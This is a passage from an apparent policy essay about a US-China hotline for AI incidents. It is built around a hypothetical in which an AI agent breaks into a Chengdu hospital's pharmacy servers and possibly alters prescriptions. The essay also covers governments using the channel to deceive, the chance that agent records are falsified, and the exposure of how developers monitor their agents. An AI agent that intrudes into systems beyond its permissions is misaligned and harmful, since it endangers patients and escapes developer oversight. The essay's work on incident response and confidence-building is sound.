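| Affected system | Pharmacy and appointment servers at a named hospital in Chengdu | That the sender knows the layout of the hospital's network |
| How to stop it | Disable one maintenance account, block two addresses and compare today's prescriptions with last night's backup | How the agent got in, and possibly who rented the two addresses |
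| Confidence | High that a program entered; low that it changed any prescriptions | How good the sender's evidence is |
| Responsible party | Under investigation | Almost nothing; a name would identify the developer and show what its agent can do |

Like Birch, the hospital can act on a warning without knowing who was responsible. Its staff need the account and the addresses to stop the remaining programs, and pharmacists can see from the confidence field that they should check prescriptions by hand until they have compared the records. The warning should include a telephone number for technical questions, but a government office can take the calls.

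Some of the other fields are more sensitive than the name. If the agent entered through a flaw that also exists in American hospitals, describing the flaw would give Chinese hackers a way into them. Washington could leave out the flaw and only tell the hospital to disable the account, but another agent might use the same flaw the next day. If a Chinese agent were in an American hospital, China's ban on disclosing unpublished flaws to foreigners could make the developer's staff afraid to supply the details. Their government would have to approve that field quickly.

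If the warning leaves out the responsible party, Chinese officials may guess that the "program" was an American intelligence operation, since a spy who expects discovery has good reason to call the break-in an accident. The timing of the warning gives some evidence about whether it really was one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Chinese officials would initially put the chance of espionage at 30% if they learned of such a break-in. They think American officials would report a real accident 60% of the time, but would warn about a spying operation that China hadn't noticed only 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an early warning lowers their suspicion to about 7%. If the hospital has already found the intrusion and complained, they might expect spies to offer the same explanation 50% of the time, so hearing it lowers their suspicion only to about 26%.

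A quick warning with a blank field may be more convincing than a complete one that arrives late. Washington could also write that the agent belonged to a private company, without naming it. This would be informative if true, but Washington could write the same thing as a cover story. The best proof would be the agent's full records, which would show what it was trying to do. But they would also reveal its abilities and how the developer monitored it, so Washington would again have to weigh transparency against security.

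Beijing should also be careful about following the instructions. Blocking an address is easy to check and reverse, but installing a repair program from a rival government could let in the spies that Beijing suspects. For that reason, neither side should send software through the channel.

### Reassurance, symbolism and deception

The best argument for a channel is that Chinese officials could mistake the hospital break-in for an American attack. During a dispute over Taiwan, they might think the United States was disabling hospitals before a war. An American message within the hour would give them another explanation to test, as Johnson's message did for the Soviets in 1967. After the American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, considered the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

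Sceptics can point out that the channel exists mainly as a sentence in two press releases. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* called the September summit "short on breakthroughs", and Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. A hotline may appeal to leaders who want something to announce, because it requires little of them and limits neither country's AI. Under the 2015 arrangement, officials held meetings about a hotline, but there is no public evidence that it helped. Still, a channel that requires so little would be worth having if it prevented even one serious mistake. The two governments could answer much of the criticism by naming the channel's operators and announcing regular tests.

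Either side could also use the channel to deceive, by passing off espionage as an accident or by sending a false alarm to see which systems the other checks and how long the checks take. If Beijing replied that it had already found the program, Washington would learn how good Chinese monitoring is. The recipient can limit what it reveals by acknowledging receipt immediately and saying nothing about its own findings until it has a reason to.

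Distrust about motives goes beyond individual messages. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. On the American side, Trachtenberg's argument about hostile aims would also apply to AI. These suspicions don't justify refusing a warning that engineers can check in their own logs, but they are good reasons not to rely on the channel for news of every incident. Brezhnev's message about Afghanistan didn't deceive Carter, who could compare it with American intelligence.

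### Putting a neutral body in the middle

A technical organisation that neither government controls could receive warnings and pass them on. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the trade-off they describe, since it could examine secret material and report only whether a state had kept its promise. In the hospital case, the organisation's experts could read the agent's records and tell Beijing whether they were consistent with an accident, without describing the model.

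Both governments would have to trust the organisation to report honestly and to keep spies out. The CIA reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, which is a discouraging precedent. An AI body would hold records that both countries' intelligence services would want, and its experts would probably have worked for companies or governments on one side. Records can also be false, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack found, so the body might need access to the developer's systems to check them.

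The exchange also could not hide the sender of a warning if only the United States and China took part. Even with 20 members, the source might be easy to guess, because few countries have companies that build the most capable agents.

Nuclear safety offers a more encouraging precedent. After Chernobyl, governments quickly negotiated a convention that requires a state to notify other countries, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, of a reactor accident whose fallout could reach them and affect their safety. The notice covers the time, place and nature of the accident and its assumed cause. But the agency was already almost 30 years old by then, and AI has no equivalent organisation that both the United States and China accept.

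A neutral intermediary would also add a step in the first hour, while the pharmacy's records are still at risk, so the direct channel is better then. The intermediary would be more useful in the following weeks, when the hospital has removed the programs and Beijing still wants to know whether the break-in was an accident.
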